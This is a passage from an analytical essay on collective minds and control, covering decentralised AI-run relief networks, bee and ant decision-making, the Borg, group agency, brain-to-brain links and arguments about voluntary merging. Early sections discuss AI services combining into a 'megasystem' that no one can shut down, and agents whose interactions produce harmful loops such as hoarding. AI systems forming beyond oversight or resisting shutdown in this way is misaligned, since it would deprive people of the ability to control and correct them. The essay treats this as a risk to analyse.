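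Open weights protect the sites from a supplier that turns against them, because nobody can take back a downloaded file. But if all 100 sites download the same model, a flaw in it will affect all of them, even though each site controls its own copy.

### A system that nobody controls

Dispersal can also lead to the opposite failure, in which no one can stop a harmful system. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Schneider (2024) worries that AI services from competing companies could combine into a "megasystem". Companies have strong reasons to link their services, which adapt to one another and to their users. Their combined behaviour may then surprise their builders, just as studying a single bird does not explain how a flock moves. Each company tests its own product, but no company or government has authority over the whole.

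Schneider adds that it may be hard to tell where such a system begins and ends, because one app can be part of several networks at once. She calls this the network identification problem. A regulator who wanted to shut down a dangerous megasystem might not know which programs to turn off.

Even simple programs can interact to produce results that none of their owners want. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a book about flies. One seller's program apparently set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of changes multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and the higher one passed $23 million before somebody stepped in.

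The trading sites could create a similar loop. Suppose every site's AI tries to keep 10% more water filters than its neighbours, in case of a shortage. Each site's purchases raise its neighbours' targets, so the sites hoard filters even though none of them has decided to cause a shortage. There is no allocator to tell them all to stop.

Schneider goes further and suggests that a megasystem might develop its own goals. Her evidence for this is weaker. She cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek and learned to keep useful objects away from their opponents. But OpenAI had trained the agents to win that game. The experiment shows that competing agents can discover tactics nobody planned, not that separate services could merge into a new agent.

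Groups of language models have shown some unplanned collective behaviour. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli put 24 to 200 agents in a naming game. The agents met in random pairs, and each earned points if both chose the same name. The group settled on a shared name, although no agent could see the whole group. The group could strongly favour one name even when individual agents had no such preference at the start, so testing each agent alone would not have predicted the group's behaviour. A committed minority could sometimes change the convention.

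The larger groups that exist are poor evidence of what independent agents would do. The swarms of up to 1,000 agents that built software in 2026 each had a single operator. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had 1.5 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them. The site also had no means of checking whether a post came from an AI or a person. None of these cases shows independent services forming a lasting system with aims of its own, but the more modest danger of a harmful loop that no one planned has already occurred.

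Stopping such a loop may require some central power, but only a narrow one. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped send American share prices down sharply, though they largely recovered within the hour. Regulators later introduced automatic pauses of a few minutes in the trading of individual shares whose prices move too fast. These pauses don't control what anyone buys. Many DAOs have emergency councils that can also pause operations. Madhwal and colleagues point out that such a council is a second centre of authority, so it matters what it can do, how long its powers last and whether ordinary members can replace it.

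### What has to be dispersed

The authority to change the rules and the ability to leave protect members most. Members who have both can replace a bad model, move to other computers or demand their data. If they have neither, running the system on 100 separate computers won't protect them, because whoever writes the rules can control all 100.

In a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a few delegates may end up in control even when members can vote, so members need some way to leave if they keep losing. But the right to leave helps little if they must leave everything behind. When Bitcoin's users disagreed about its rules, some copied the entire transaction record and continued separately as Bitcoin Cash. A relief site can't copy a truck, so its freedom to leave depends on owning the truck, having an income and being able to buy fuel from someone else.

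A site needs its own records to run itself after leaving the network, and some of the network's records to prove that it has been treated unfairly. Neither purpose requires every site to hold all the data.

The model and the hardware can be more centralized without giving anyone much power over the sites, as long as a good substitute is available. Open models are currently close enough to closed ones for this to be true of most relief work. If open models fell several years behind, or one company owned nearly all the suitable computers, the supplier could threaten to cut off a site as effectively as the relief agency can. Using a variety of models would still be worth paying for because it limits shared mistakes, though it does more to protect people from accidents than from someone trying to control them.

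Counting machines or members can therefore mislead us about how widely control is shared. Suppose one network runs a single model in a single data centre, but each site has one vote, owns its stock and could switch to another supplier within a month. A second network has 100 models on 100 computers, but one delegate controls the rules and a site that leaves forfeits its trucks. A nurse who wanted to refuse an order would be safer in the first network, even though the second looks more distributed.

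## What do the hive and Borg comparisons get right, and what do they miss?

Real colonies of bees and ants have no allocator, and their members compete and sometimes cheat, but in everyday speech a hive means thousands of workers obeying a queen. The Borg also had no ruler when they first appeared, and gained a Queen only seven years later. People who compare a centrally run network to a hive or to the Borg may therefore have quite different dangers in mind.

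### How a honeybee swarm chooses a home

In late spring or early summer, a strong honeybee colony divides. The old queen leaves with about half the workers, and they hang in a cluster from a branch until they find a new home. In a 2006 article for American Scientist, the biologists Thomas Seeley and Kirk Visscher and the engineer Kevin Passino describe how a swarm of up to 10,000 bees chooses one. A few hundred scouts search while the rest keep still to save energy. The scouts prefer a hollow of at least 20 litres, high off the ground, with a small entrance.

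A scout that finds a suitable hollow flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the swarm. She runs forward while shaking her body, then circles back and repeats the circuit. The angle of the run gives the direction of the site, and the length of the run gives the distance. Her first dance may have 100 or more circuits for an excellent site, but only a dozen or so for a mediocre one. Other scouts follow the dance and fly out to inspect the site. They dance for it only if they also judge it to be good, so one scout's mistake doesn't spread far.

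Each time a scout returns from her site, she dances about 15 fewer circuits than before. A scout who starts with 90 circuits will perform 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315, while one who starts with 30 will perform 30 + 15 = 45. A threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in total advertising, and the recruits then add their own dances. The decline also means that every scout eventually stops, even if her site is excellent. In simulations, swarms whose dances shrank more slowly than in nature often split between sites.

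Scouts also interfere with each other's dances. A scout can butt her head against a dancer while giving a short buzz, known as a stop signal, and a dancer that receives enough of these stops dancing. Seeley and five colleagues (2011) took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural hollows and gave each a choice of two identical boxes. They marked scouts that visited one box with pink paint and scouts that visited the other with yellow. While the swarms were still deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box, and only 24 from scouts that had visited their own. When two further swarms had just one box, 26% of dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% when there were two boxes.

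These signals can prevent a deadlock. In the team's mathematical model, two equally good sites could keep equal numbers of supporters indefinitely if stop signals were rare. With enough signals, a small lead that arose by chance would grow until the swarm settled on one site. Similarly, in models of decision-making in primate brains, groups of neurons that favour different options inhibit each other. So the way a swarm makes decisions does have something in common with the way a brain does.

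The scouts respond to a quorum at one site rather than waiting for everyone to agree. Swarms began to prepare for flight once about 15 bees were visible together at a box, which meant about 150 were visiting it overall. The scouts then returned to the cluster and made a high-pitched piping signal that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. To test this explanation, Seeley, Visscher and Passino put five identical boxes side by side so that the scouts would spread out among them. Four swarms took an average of 442 minutes to leave, compared with 196 minutes with only one box.

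The method usually works well. When the researchers offered swarms one 40-litre box and four cramped 15-litre ones, the bees chose the large box in four of five trials. The warm-up before takeoff usually takes an hour or more, and by then most dancers for other sites have stopped. Occasionally a swarm took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for different sites, and then could not fly away.

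### What the queen does

The queen has no special say in choosing the colony's home. In *Book Review*, a short review of Seeley's book *Honeybee Democracy*, Susan Milius reports that he calls the queen a "Royal Ovipositer", not a "Royal Decider". The queen lays about 1,500 eggs on a summer day, and the workers handle the colony's other affairs. Her name in many languages is "mother bee", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the House of the Bees, Rival Queens Fight to the Death* (2026).

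She does influence the workers through the chemicals she gives off. McAfee, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Elevated virus infection of honey bee queens reduces methyl oleate production*, found that infected queens produce less of a substance that discourages workers from raising new queens. In field trials, artificial blends containing the substance had the same effect. UBC's account of the research, *Why honey bees overthrow their queen* (2025), explains that workers can smell the queen's weakness and start preparing her successor. Raising a queen takes many workers. In the experiments in *Social and nutritional factors controlling the growth of honey bee (Apis mellifera)*, 50 workers could not raise a queen from a day-old larva and 100 did it badly, but 200 did about as well as an ordinary colony. The workers can therefore replace the member at the centre, which the relief sites cannot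 do.

Workers also have interests of their own. They can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers usually eat these eggs within hours. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) describes two explanations for this. One depends on family ties. If the queen has mated with *n* males, biologists put a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son at

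0.125 + 0.25/*n*,

while her relatedness to the queen's sons is always 0.25. With one mate the figure is 0.375, so a worker should prefer her nephews to her brothers. With more than two mates, as in honeybees, she should prefer her brothers and destroy her sisters' eggs.

The other explanation is that egg-laying takes workers away from useful jobs. Rob Hammond and Laurent Keller surveyed 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found that queens produced most of the males no matter how closely related the workers were. This supports that explanation, though it doesn't make family ties irrelevant. Either way, the colony's apparent harmony depends partly on enforcement, which *Multicellularity in animals* compares to the way the immune system suppresses cancer. In the hive, the enforcers are ordinary workers, and none of them has authority over the rest.

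### How ants assign work without orders

An ant colony has to adjust how many ants work on each task as conditions change. Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, studied how harvester ants in the New Mexico desert do this when they gather seeds. An ant loses water while it searches, and the colony gets its water from the fats in the seeds, so sending out too many ants when food is scarce wastes water. But "no insect directs the behavior of another", so no ant can order the others to stay in the nest.

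The colony relies on meetings in the entrance tunnel. A returning ant drops its seed there and touches antennae with ants waiting to go out. When seeds are plentiful, ants find them sooner and come back more often, so the waiting ants have more meetings and leave sooner. In 62 field trials, the researchers kept returning ants out of the nest for about three minutes, and fewer ants set out.

Their model needs only a short rule. Let *A* be the number of ants that return with food in a given period, and *D* the number that leave. The departure rate, α, changes from one period to the next by

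α(new) = α(old) − *qD* + *cA*,

where *D* counts departures in the previous period and α cannot fall below a small minimum. Each return raises the rate by *c*, and each departure lowers it by *q*, since there is then one fewer ant waiting. The researchers set *q* at 0.05 and fitted *c* to each trial. If *c* is also 0.05, about one ant leaves for each that returns. If the rate is 0.8 ants per second and returns stop, 16 departures will bring it down to the minimum of 0.01. Because the researchers adjusted *c* to match the observations, the model shows that a rule of this kind would be enough, not that ants follow exactly this one.

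The ants do respond to particular smells. For *Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers' Decisions* (2013), Greene, Pinter-Wollman and Gordon put artificial ants into nests. More foragers went out only when the artificial ants carried both the smell of food and the smell of a forager.

Gordon's *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects* (2015) contrasts such processes with a factory, where a manager tells each worker where to go. She finds little evidence that individual ants specialise for long. In 276 of 326 ant genera, the workers in a colony are all about the same size and move between jobs such as caring for larvae and gathering food. This helps a colony recover from losses, because one worker can take over from another.

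A relief network could not copy this, because its drivers can't replace its surgeons. Teams of AI agents are more like ants, since their members are often copies of one model. But many of these teams have a lead agent that gives orders, while an ant colony has no leader. Matthews (2023), in *Hive and Distributed Mind*, quotes the biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson: "There is no overseer or 'brain caste'".

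### Two versions of the Borg

The Borg first appeared in May 1989, in an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. They had no leader, and none of them seemed to be an individual. The Borg Queen arrived in the 1996 film *Star Trek: First Contact*, whose makers wanted a single villain who could confront the heroes in person. According to SlashFilm's *Star Trek's Writers Didn't Invent The Borg Queen*, she was the idea of a Paramount executive. SlashFilm's *Creating Star Trek's Borg Queen Was A Unique Challenge Behind The Scenes* quotes Ronald Moore, one of the film's writers, calling her "antithetical to the idea of the Borg".

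It isn't entirely clear whether the Borg Queen rules the collective or speaks for it. hobbyDB's *Borg Queen*, a collectors' guide, notes that her lines in the film suggest she expresses the intelligence of the whole collective. In the later series *Star Trek: Voyager*, she gives it commands and once overrides it. Christine Dinh's *Everything You Need to Know About the Borg Queen*, on the official *Star Trek* website, says she gives the hive mind order and direction "like the queen of an insect colony". Real queens don't direct their colonies, so the comparison rests on a popular mistake about bees.

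Only a Borg collective with a commanding Queen has a central allocator, because the Queen can choose goals for everyone else. In the 1989 version, a drone could not refuse an order because it had no separate will, but it also had no ruler.

### Five kinds of collective

| | Central authority | Shared goals | Shared experience | Freedom to leave | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beehive | None | Mostly, with conflict over who reproduces | No sign of any | Very little, as a lone worker soon dies | The colony's offspring, and any beekeeper |
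| The Borg | None in 1989; a Queen from 1996 | Yes | Yes | None without a rescue | The collective, or its Queen |
| Firm | Managers, under the owners | In part | None | Workers can resign | Owners, and usually workers and customers |
| Market | None | None needed | None | Traders can change partners, but few can stop trading | Mostly people with money or something to sell |
| Relief network with one allocator | The allocator, run by the agency | In part | None | Little, as the agency holds the whole budget | People in need, if the agency serves them well |

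On these features, the relief network is most like a firm, except that its members are much less free to leave. It differs from the Borg most clearly in shared experience, which is what the term "hive mind" refers to. The absence of a ruler doesn't show whether a group's members want the same thing. Neither a beehive nor a market has one, but bees share most of their goals, while traders need not share any.

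### A group can hold a view that most of its members reject

People often treat firms, courts and governments as if they had minds, and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have given an account of when this makes sense. Their main example, the discursive dilemma, builds on earlier work by legal scholars. In it, three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. Under the law, the defendant owes damages only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

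| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Must the defendant pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Three judges can each be consistent and still reach inconsistent findings by majority vote. They could find, by two votes to one each time, that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant doesn't have to pay.

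The court can avoid this by voting only on the verdict. The defendant then wins, but the court can't give reasons that a majority supports. Or it can vote on the two earlier questions and let the answers decide the verdict. The defendant then has to pay, even though two of the three judges disagree. In that case, the court holds a view that most of its members reject, and it can defend that view with reasons and apply them to the next case.

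Such cases need not be rare. If each judge answered the first two questions by tossing a coin, six of the 64 equally likely sets of answers, or about 9%, would produce the dilemma. For a very large court, the figure would be close to 25%. Real judges have reasons for their answers, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

A group can even adopt a view that all its members reject. Suppose the relief agency will close a site if and only if demand has fallen, a neighbouring clinic has room and the road between them is safe. Three managers vote on each condition, and each votes against a different one. Each condition passes two to one, so the site closes, although every manager thinks it should stay open.

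List and Pettit proved that, on connected questions like these, no voting rule can simultaneously accept every consistent set of individual views, count all voters equally, settle every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and always give complete and consistent answers. They conclude that a group must give up one of these features to act coherently. A group that does so may become a group agent, with beliefs and goals that nobody could work out by polling its members on each question.

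This gives the hive comparison some support, because a group such as the three judges can have a view of its own even though its members have separate minds. But one way around the theorem is to let a single member decide everything, so a network with one allocator can be perfectly consistent. It might look like one mind from outside, even though its "view" is only the allocator's.

Whether a group could also be conscious is a separate question. SelfAwarePatterns' *Maybe we're already part of a hive mind*, a 2025 blog post, suggests that companies and nations may already be group minds. It mentions the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that materialist theories might imply that the United States is conscious. The post also predicts that a real hive mind would contain competing impulses, as a brain does, and would take little notice of individual people. Nobody has a test that could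 settle whether a group is conscious, and even if a country were, its citizens would still need to know whether they could vote or emigrate.

### How much would minds have to share?

In *We, Borg*, an essay apparently from the late 1990s, the researcher Anders Sandberg treats a Borg-like collective, which he calls a "borganism", as an engineering problem. He asks how much information its members would have to exchange. He estimates that speech and body language carry 10 to 100 bits per second. The bundle of nerves between the two halves of a human brain could in theory carry about 10¹⁰ bits per second, and Sandberg thinks two people might need a similar connection to become parts of one mind.

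At 100 bits per second, speech would need more than three years to carry what the two halves of a brain could exchange in one second. These figures are rough, and Sandberg recognises that a slower connection might be enough for minds to merge, since conscious thought seems to handle only about 100 bits per second. He also thinks that merging may be a matter of degree. But present technology is nowhere near the rate he gives for the two halves of a brain. In experiments that Matthews describes, equipment detected a simple imagined movement in one person's brain and sent a signal to another person, who saw flashes of light.

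Controlling people takes far less information than merging their minds. Suppose each relief site sends a 5,000-character report every evening. That is about 40,000 bits a day, or less than half a bit per second. An order to send 400 filters to site 40 takes a few hundred bits. An allocator that can cut off a site's fuel could therefore dominate people through a connection about 20 billion times slower than the one between the halves of a brain.

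The layout of a merged mind would matter too. Sandberg points out that if every member were linked to every other, the number of links would grow roughly with the square of the membership, and the group would have a best size. Suppose each member must spend 1% of its time keeping up with each of the others. In a group of 50, each member spends 49% of its time keeping up, and the group does as much work as about 25 undistracted people. In a group of 100, that share rises to 99%, and the group does the work of one person.

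Other layouts need fewer links. In a hypercube, each of *N* members has only log₂*N* links. In a group of 128, each member would have seven links, for a total of 448, compared with 8,128 if every member were linked to every other. A message would cross at most seven links. A hierarchy needs even fewer links, but its top level can easily become a bottleneck.

Something would also have to decide which members to connect for each job. Sandberg suggests the Borg Queen could do this, since she claims to bring order to chaos, but he thinks a market among the members might work as well. So a merged mind would not necessarily have a ruler. If it did use a single organising unit, that unit would have access to the members' thoughts, which no existing employer or government has.

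Merging might not end conflict. Sandberg expects that some members of a borganism would do less than their share and that this habit could spread quickly through their close connections. The collective could track what everyone was doing, although some forms of selfishness would be hard to detect. Like a beehive, it might have to police its members.

### Where the likeness is real

Ronnie Lipschutz and Rebecca Hester argue in their essay *We are the Borg!* that modern societies are becoming more like the Borg, even though nobody is about to build a collective mind. Cameras, phones and health monitors record more and more of what people do, and software finds patterns in the data. By one estimate, the number of internet-connected sensors rose from 10 million in 2007 to 3.5 billion in 2013. The philosopher John Danaher discusses the essay in an article for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology.

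Lipschutz and Hester think fear of risk draws people into such a network. After a terrorist attack, for example, a government adds more surveillance, and many citizens accept it because they want to be safe. Danaher gives the example of health trackers, which people buy to get fit. Insurers and governments could later use the readings to put pressure on people who take risks. Unlike members of the Borg, who are captured by force, these people would have agreed to each step.

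By Danaher's definition, a society becomes more Borg-like as it reduces the diversity of individual identities and the room for autonomy (people's ability to form their own aims, act on them, and refuse or leave). He points out that every society does this to some extent, since laws and customs restrain everyone. He also doubts that current technology can read minds on a large scale. He thinks much depends on who controls the equipment, because a phone that helps the police watch a protester can also record a racist attack.

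His definition combines uniformity with a lack of autonomy, but a network can have one without the other. The relief allocator needs midwives, mechanics and accountants and has no reason to make them alike, yet it could still leave them very little autonomy. Heylighen's objection that uniform members cope badly with change counts against the Borg, but not against a network that tightly controls a varied staff. Autonomy is therefore the more important part of the definition for judging a centrally run network.

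The Borg comparison captures some real dangers to autonomy. The Borg absorb what other species know and use it for their own purposes. Similarly, an allocator that learns a driver's routes from the truck's records keeps them after the driver leaves. A drone can't leave the collective, and a site that owns no fuel or trucks would find it very hard to leave the network. Drones also come to depend on their connection. Sandberg expects the same of a closely linked borganism, whose members might need a permanent link because others did part of their thinking. Staff who no longer know how to plan a delivery have a milder form of this problem.

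### Control without merging

In *Graph Minds*, the writer Venkatesh Rao argues that "Fear of the Borg" discourages people from exploring collective intelligence. People enjoy losing themselves in a crowd when they dance, pray or fight, but they tend to find the idea of thinking together sinister, even though they already do it through markets, bureaucracies and companies. Rao says he can't recall any mainstream story that presents advanced collective thinking as good, but he allows that the fear may be justified.

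Rao is probably right that fiction makes collective thinking look worse than it is. Scout bees in a swarm and judges on a court reach joint decisions without losing their individuality. He also notices that people seem to fear being absorbed into a collective more than being enslaved by an alien intelligence, which he calls "merely oppression". With the networks they could build soon, people should fear oppression more, because an allocator can oppress them through ordinary messages and control of their supplies, while absorbing their minds would take technology that nobody has.

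The hive mind comparison also hides conflicts of interest. Drones all want what the collective wants, so nobody has to ask whose goals it serves. In the relief network, people on the coast and in the hills want the same trucks, and nurses may want shorter shifts while the agency wants more patients treated. Somebody has to settle these disputes, and much of an allocator's power comes from doing so. Members who still have their own aims can protect themselves by objecting and organising, but an allocator can set them against each other by offering some sites better terms.

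The comparison also leaves no room for an owner outside the collective. Real beehives are a better guide here than the Borg, because many of them belong to a beekeeper. People have long captured swarms from branches and put them into man-made hives before the scouts could finish choosing a home. Beekeepers take honey, replace queens and decide where the hives will stand. Each February, California almond growers pay American beekeepers to send well over a million hives to pollinate their trees. The bees still decide among themselves which flowers to visit, but they don't choose the orchard.

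The trading version of the relief network could be in a similar position if one company owned the marketplace and took a cut of every deal. Someone who asked only whether the network had a queen would overlook the company. Some beekeepers make it harder for a swarm to leave by clipping one of the queen's wings so that she can't fly. When the swarm sets off without her, it usually comes back.

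## Would joining a collective mind be bad if people chose it?

The Borg capture their members, so it is hard to tell how much of the horror comes from the merged mind and how much from being captured. In *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (2020), the philosophers John Danaher and Steve Petersen separate the two by imagining a polite Borg. This collective has absorbed countless cultures, but when it visits Earth it respects people's attachment to their individuality and lets each person choose whether to merge. They think merging could be a good choice, though not the only good one, and they oppose forcing it on anyone.

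Someone might defend a central allocator with the argument that giving up a separate will can be good. If it can, a network that only requires obedience may look harmless.

### What merging would mean

In the broad sense that Danaher and Petersen use, a hivemind exists whenever individuals together form an additional agent that matters morally. A close couple or a well-run company may already qualify. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the collective. They no longer have moral value of their own, and nobody could recover them as separate agents. The two kinds differ in degree, and the polite Borg offers the narrow one.

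Members of a collective mind can merge along two scales. Rational unity is how much they share beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation. Unity of experience is how much they see, hear and feel the same things. A surgical team may have a lot of rational unity for a few hours but no unity of experience. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins whose brains join at the thalamus, seem to share experiences but not tastes. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) reports that each twin can describe what the other's eyes see, and that Krista reacts when Tatiana eats something Krista dislikes.

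### What brains have sent each other so far

Nobody could build such a collective today. *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) describes the first direct link between human brains. When one person imagined moving a hand, a magnetic pulse to another person's brain made that person's hand move.

Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues sent whole words from one person's brain to another's (*Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies*, 2014). A person in India imagined moving the hands for a 1 and the feet for a 0, and electrodes on the scalp picked up the difference. A computer emailed each digit to France, where a robot held a magnetic coil to the receiver's head. The coil's angle determined whether the receiver saw a flash of light for 1 or no flash for 0. The word "hola" took 20 bits, and the researchers sent seven copies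 so that a majority vote could correct errors. About 11% of the bits arrived wrong, but the vote recovered the word. At two bits a minute, 140 bits take 70 minutes. That rate is about 300 billion times slower than the connection Sandberg thought two people might need to become parts of one mind.

In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019) linked three people in a game like Tetris. Two senders could see whether a falling block needed turning, but the receiver, who decided whether to turn it, could not. Each sender answered by concentrating on one of two flickering lights, so the equipment detected which light they were attending to, not their thoughts about the block. The receiver saw a flash for yes and nothing for no. The five groups succeeded in an average of 13 of 16 trials, where guessing would yield eight, even though the experimenters falsified one sender's answers in ten of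 the trials. Receivers gradually learned to trust the other sender. For safety, the researchers left eight seconds between pulses to the receiver, which would limit such a link to 7.5 bits a minute.

*Mine or Yours?* (2026) still describes the signals in such experiments as simple and mostly binary. Reading from brains has advanced much faster than writing to them. Zohny and Savulescu cite systems that turn a person's brain signals into sentences at 62 and 78 words a minute, and Stoddard (2026), in *Brain implant restores gestures, speech for some paralysis patients through virtual avatars*, reports on a device that may let paralysed people talk and gesture at the same time. But there is no way to transfer imagined scenes or thoughts into another brain, as Bentley (2026) points out in *Can your brain talk to others while asleep?*

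In 2020 Danaher and Petersen thought a high degree of shared experience might soon be possible, but these experiments give little reason to expect that. The receiver has to interpret a flash as "yes", much as people interpret a doorbell, and the sender never sees the flash.

### The argument for openness

Danaher and Petersen begin by trying to make readers willing to consider the offer. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

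1. If moral norms change dramatically over time and between cultures, people should be open to the possibility that their own norms are wrong, and to experimenting with others.
2. Moral norms do change in this way. A white man in Europe in the late 1700s would probably have endorsed slavery and legal torture.
3. People should therefore be open to the possibility that their own norms are wrong, and to experimenting with others.

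They add that Western individualism, which treats each person as the main unit of moral concern, is just one set of norms. Early Greek societies put the family and the state first, and many Buddhists deny that there is a lasting self.

The second premise is true, and the first is reasonable as long as it asks people only to consider alternatives. Experimenting with them needs a stronger reason, since people can consider bringing back slavery and reject the idea without trying it. Danaher and Petersen agree that openness needs standards, and they propose to judge the hivemind by goods that most people already value. But in their historical example, ending slavery and legal torture protected individuals whom others had treated as tools, so the example, if anything, supports individualism.

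They also expect people to approach merging gradually. A wife might use an implant to send her husband a silent message from a party, and later a grandmother might watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes. Each step could appeal to the people who took it, but their standards might change along the way, so they could end up taking a step they would have had good reason to reject at the start.

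### Four reasons to merge

For Danaher and Petersen, merging only has to offer enough to make up for what people lose, because every way of life involves giving something up. Devoted parents, for example, may give up part of a career.

One possible gain is intimacy. Friends and lovers want to know each other fully, but their minds stay separate, and shared experience could remove that barrier. A critic might reply that intimacy needs two people. Danaher and Petersen answer that a partial merger could leave some separateness, and that people who want intimacy are trying to remove barriers anyway. The point about partial mergers is convincing, but it doesn't support joining the polite Borg, because a complete merger would leave nobody to be close to.

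Another possible benefit is better problem-solving. Modern science often depends on large teams in which no one person understands the whole result, and Danaher and Petersen expect harder problems to require greater rational unity. But bees choose good homes without merging their minds. Each scout inspects sites independently and can catch other scouts' mistakes, a check that a group with one set of beliefs would lose.

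Danaher and Petersen also hope that merging would make people impartial. They draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that a person's identity over time is only a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and other mental states. When he accepted this, he wrote, "the walls of my glass tunnel disappeared", and he felt closer to other people. Merging would go further and remove the distinction between oneself and others. But a merged mind that feeds its hungry members is only looking after itself, and it could still be ruthless towards outsiders, as the Borg are. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer, 2020) also rejects Parfit's inference from this view of identity to the claim that the separateness of persons is morally unimportant.

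The last gain is meaning. On most secular theories, a meaningful life requires satisfaction, valuable achievements or both, and a collective could have these too. Some philosophers think people find meaning by becoming part of something larger, and merging would do that. A collective might also live for a long time. But Danaher and Petersen later compare complete merging to voluntary euthanasia. If the self dies on joining, it can't enjoy the collective's long life, even if parts of its mind continue.

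These arguments do more for a partial merger, in which people share some experiences and remain themselves, than for the complete one on offer.

### Morality for separate people

Danaher and Petersen consider three objections, beginning with the claim that people can't simply stop being individuals. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that whoever occupies a human body has to settle on one plan of action for it, whatever the truth about identity. In 2009 Tim Christie made a related argument from biology, which Danaher discusses in a blog post, *Morality and the Separateness of Persons* (2018). Christie thinks morality as we know it depends on the facts that each human has a particular history, is a separate organism and can plan for the future. He tests this by imagining creatures that lack some of these features.

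Christie's "mergers" resemble humans, but when two unattached ones meet, they shake hands and their hands fuse for several years. Both feel pain if the shared hand is cut, but they still have separate desires. Neither can promise to be somewhere unless the other agrees to come, and no court could imprison one without imprisoning the other. Christie also imagines a "collective" whose members have separate bodies but a common mind, so they share every memory and pain. Punishing one of these bodies for a theft would be like punishing a person's hand.

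Christie infers that separateness matters morally from how much morality would have to change without it. Danaher doubts the inference, since Parfit might say that the facts that matter most are the same for every species. Creatures that need different moral rules also aren't necessarily worse off. But the examples show that the usual rules about consent, promises and punishment depend on people being separate, so nobody can count on those rules to protect the members of a hivemind.

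Danaher and Petersen reply that human culture already resembles a hive, since no individual understands well what the whole is building. They also point to people who have little sense of a lasting self, such as the philosopher Galen Strawson, who experiences his life as a series of short-lived selves. Both points are weak. People can share a culture without sharing a mind, and although Strawson may feel little connection with his younger self, he still can't feel another person's pain.

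Danaher and Petersen's best reply is that technology could remove the constraints, which Korsgaard and Christie both accept. This answers the claim that merging is impossible, but it doesn't show that merging would be good. Danaher and Petersen also suggest that a hivemind could be a larger individual with many of the values that people now attach to persons. That status might protect the hivemind from its neighbours, but it wouldn't protect a member who disagreed with the hivemind.

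### Regimes that put the group first

The second objection is that communist and nationalist regimes have already put the group before the individual, and millions of people died. Danaher and Petersen reply that these regimes weren't trying to create a group mind. Communists, for instance, wanted to end capitalism and make people freer and more equal. Danaher and Petersen add that if earlier attempts failed because people couldn't stop being separate, better technology might solve the problem.

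No regime has tried complete merging. But rulers who claimed to act for the whole have harmed people who were still separate, and the same thing could happen in a society that had merged only halfway. If people merge gradually, as Danaher and Petersen expect, they will have to live through that stage, and some societies might never get past it.

### Could anyone freely accept?

The third objection some critics might raise is that consent is meaningless for a hivemind, because it has no separate members to ask. Danaher and Petersen rightly answer that people offered the chance to join are still individuals, so the collective needs their consent at least until they have merged.

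Others might compare joining to selling oneself into slavery, which most people think nobody can validly agree to. Danaher and Petersen reply that a slave can't reverse the decision and, worse, still has a sense of individuality but no freedom. Someone who merged partially should be free to withdraw, while someone who merged completely would have no separate self left to be unfree. They therefore find euthanasia a closer comparison. This is a good answer for complete mergers, but people usually defend euthanasia as a way to end suffering. The polite Borg would ask healthy people, and it would gain a useful mind from each one who agreed. Danaher and Petersen sensibly suggest that people try a moderate merger before doing anything irreversible.

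People may feel pressure to join even if no one forces them. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* describes how supporters promote merging with machines as a way to avoid becoming obsolete at work, an argument Elon Musk has made. In *The Singularity of the Human Hive Mind*, Sirois thinks people who want to remain individuals would eventually have to give up online connection altogether, and he doubts they will.

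Suppose 100 people can merge, and staying separate is worth £1 a week to the first, £2 to the second, and so on up to £100. Each person who merges can outcompete those who haven't, which costs everyone still separate £3 a week. The first person merges out of curiosity, but the others would gain nothing from merging except escape from this loss. The second person would now lose £3 by refusing and only £2 by merging, so they join too. The loss rises to £6, so the next three join, and eventually everybody does. Nobody forced anyone, but 99 people would have preferred that nobody merge. For people to choose freely whether to merge, those who decline must still be able to earn a living and take part in public life.

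People may also be unable to know enough before accepting. Zohny and Savulescu note that merging could change what a person counts as good, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can rationally choose such a change. A trial would help, but it might alter the values of the person judging it.

### Who could leave?

Zohny and Savulescu describe three kinds of couple that differ in how much the partners share, and the right to leave means something different for each kind.

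| Couple | What they share | Who could withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Connected companions | Messages and calls | Either partner |
| Harmonised pair | Some thoughts and emotions, through a brain link | Either partner, if they can tell whose wishes are whose |
| Singular duo | One merged psychology | Only the merged mind |

Zohny and Savulescu think separation may well be justified if one member of a harmonised pair wants a "divorce", because nobody should have to share experiences with another person. But one partner might secretly control the other. They imagine a man who stimulates his partner's brain whenever she starts to question their relationship, and she mistakes the effect for her own change of heart. A record of how each partner used the link could help prove what he did, perhaps more easily than psychological abuse can now be proved in court.

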